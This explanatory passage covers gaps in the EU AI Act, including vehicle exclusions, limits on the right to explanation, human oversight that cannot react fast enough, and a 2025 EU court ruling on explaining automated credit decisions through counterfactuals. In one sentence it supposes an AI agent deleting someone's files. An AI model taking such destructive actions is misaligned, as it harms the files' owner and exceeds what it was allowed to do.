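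Even after those dates, the rules will leave gaps. Cars are largely outside these duties because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle-approval laws. An agent that deletes someone's files would not usually count as high-risk, so the Act would not require its developer to keep the log that the files' owner needs. A passer-by puzzled by a machine has no right to an explanation, because that right covers only people seriously affected by a decision.

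Human oversight also depends on time. A loan officer may have a day to question a system's recommendation. The operator in Uber's car had the power to intervene, but the alert came too late to help. The Act requires companies to consider people's tendency to trust a machine too much, which matters in both cases. But the Act can't make a person react faster, so a fast machine also needs automatic limits.

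People in the EU already have some rights under data protection law when a computer makes an important decision about them without human involvement. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

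The court suggested it could be enough to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result. This is the same method as changing one entry in the microwave oven's table. If a higher income would have led to approval but a different address would not, the customer learns something she can check or challenge. The company can run this test even on a neural network nobody can read, if it has kept her data and the version of the model that assessed her.
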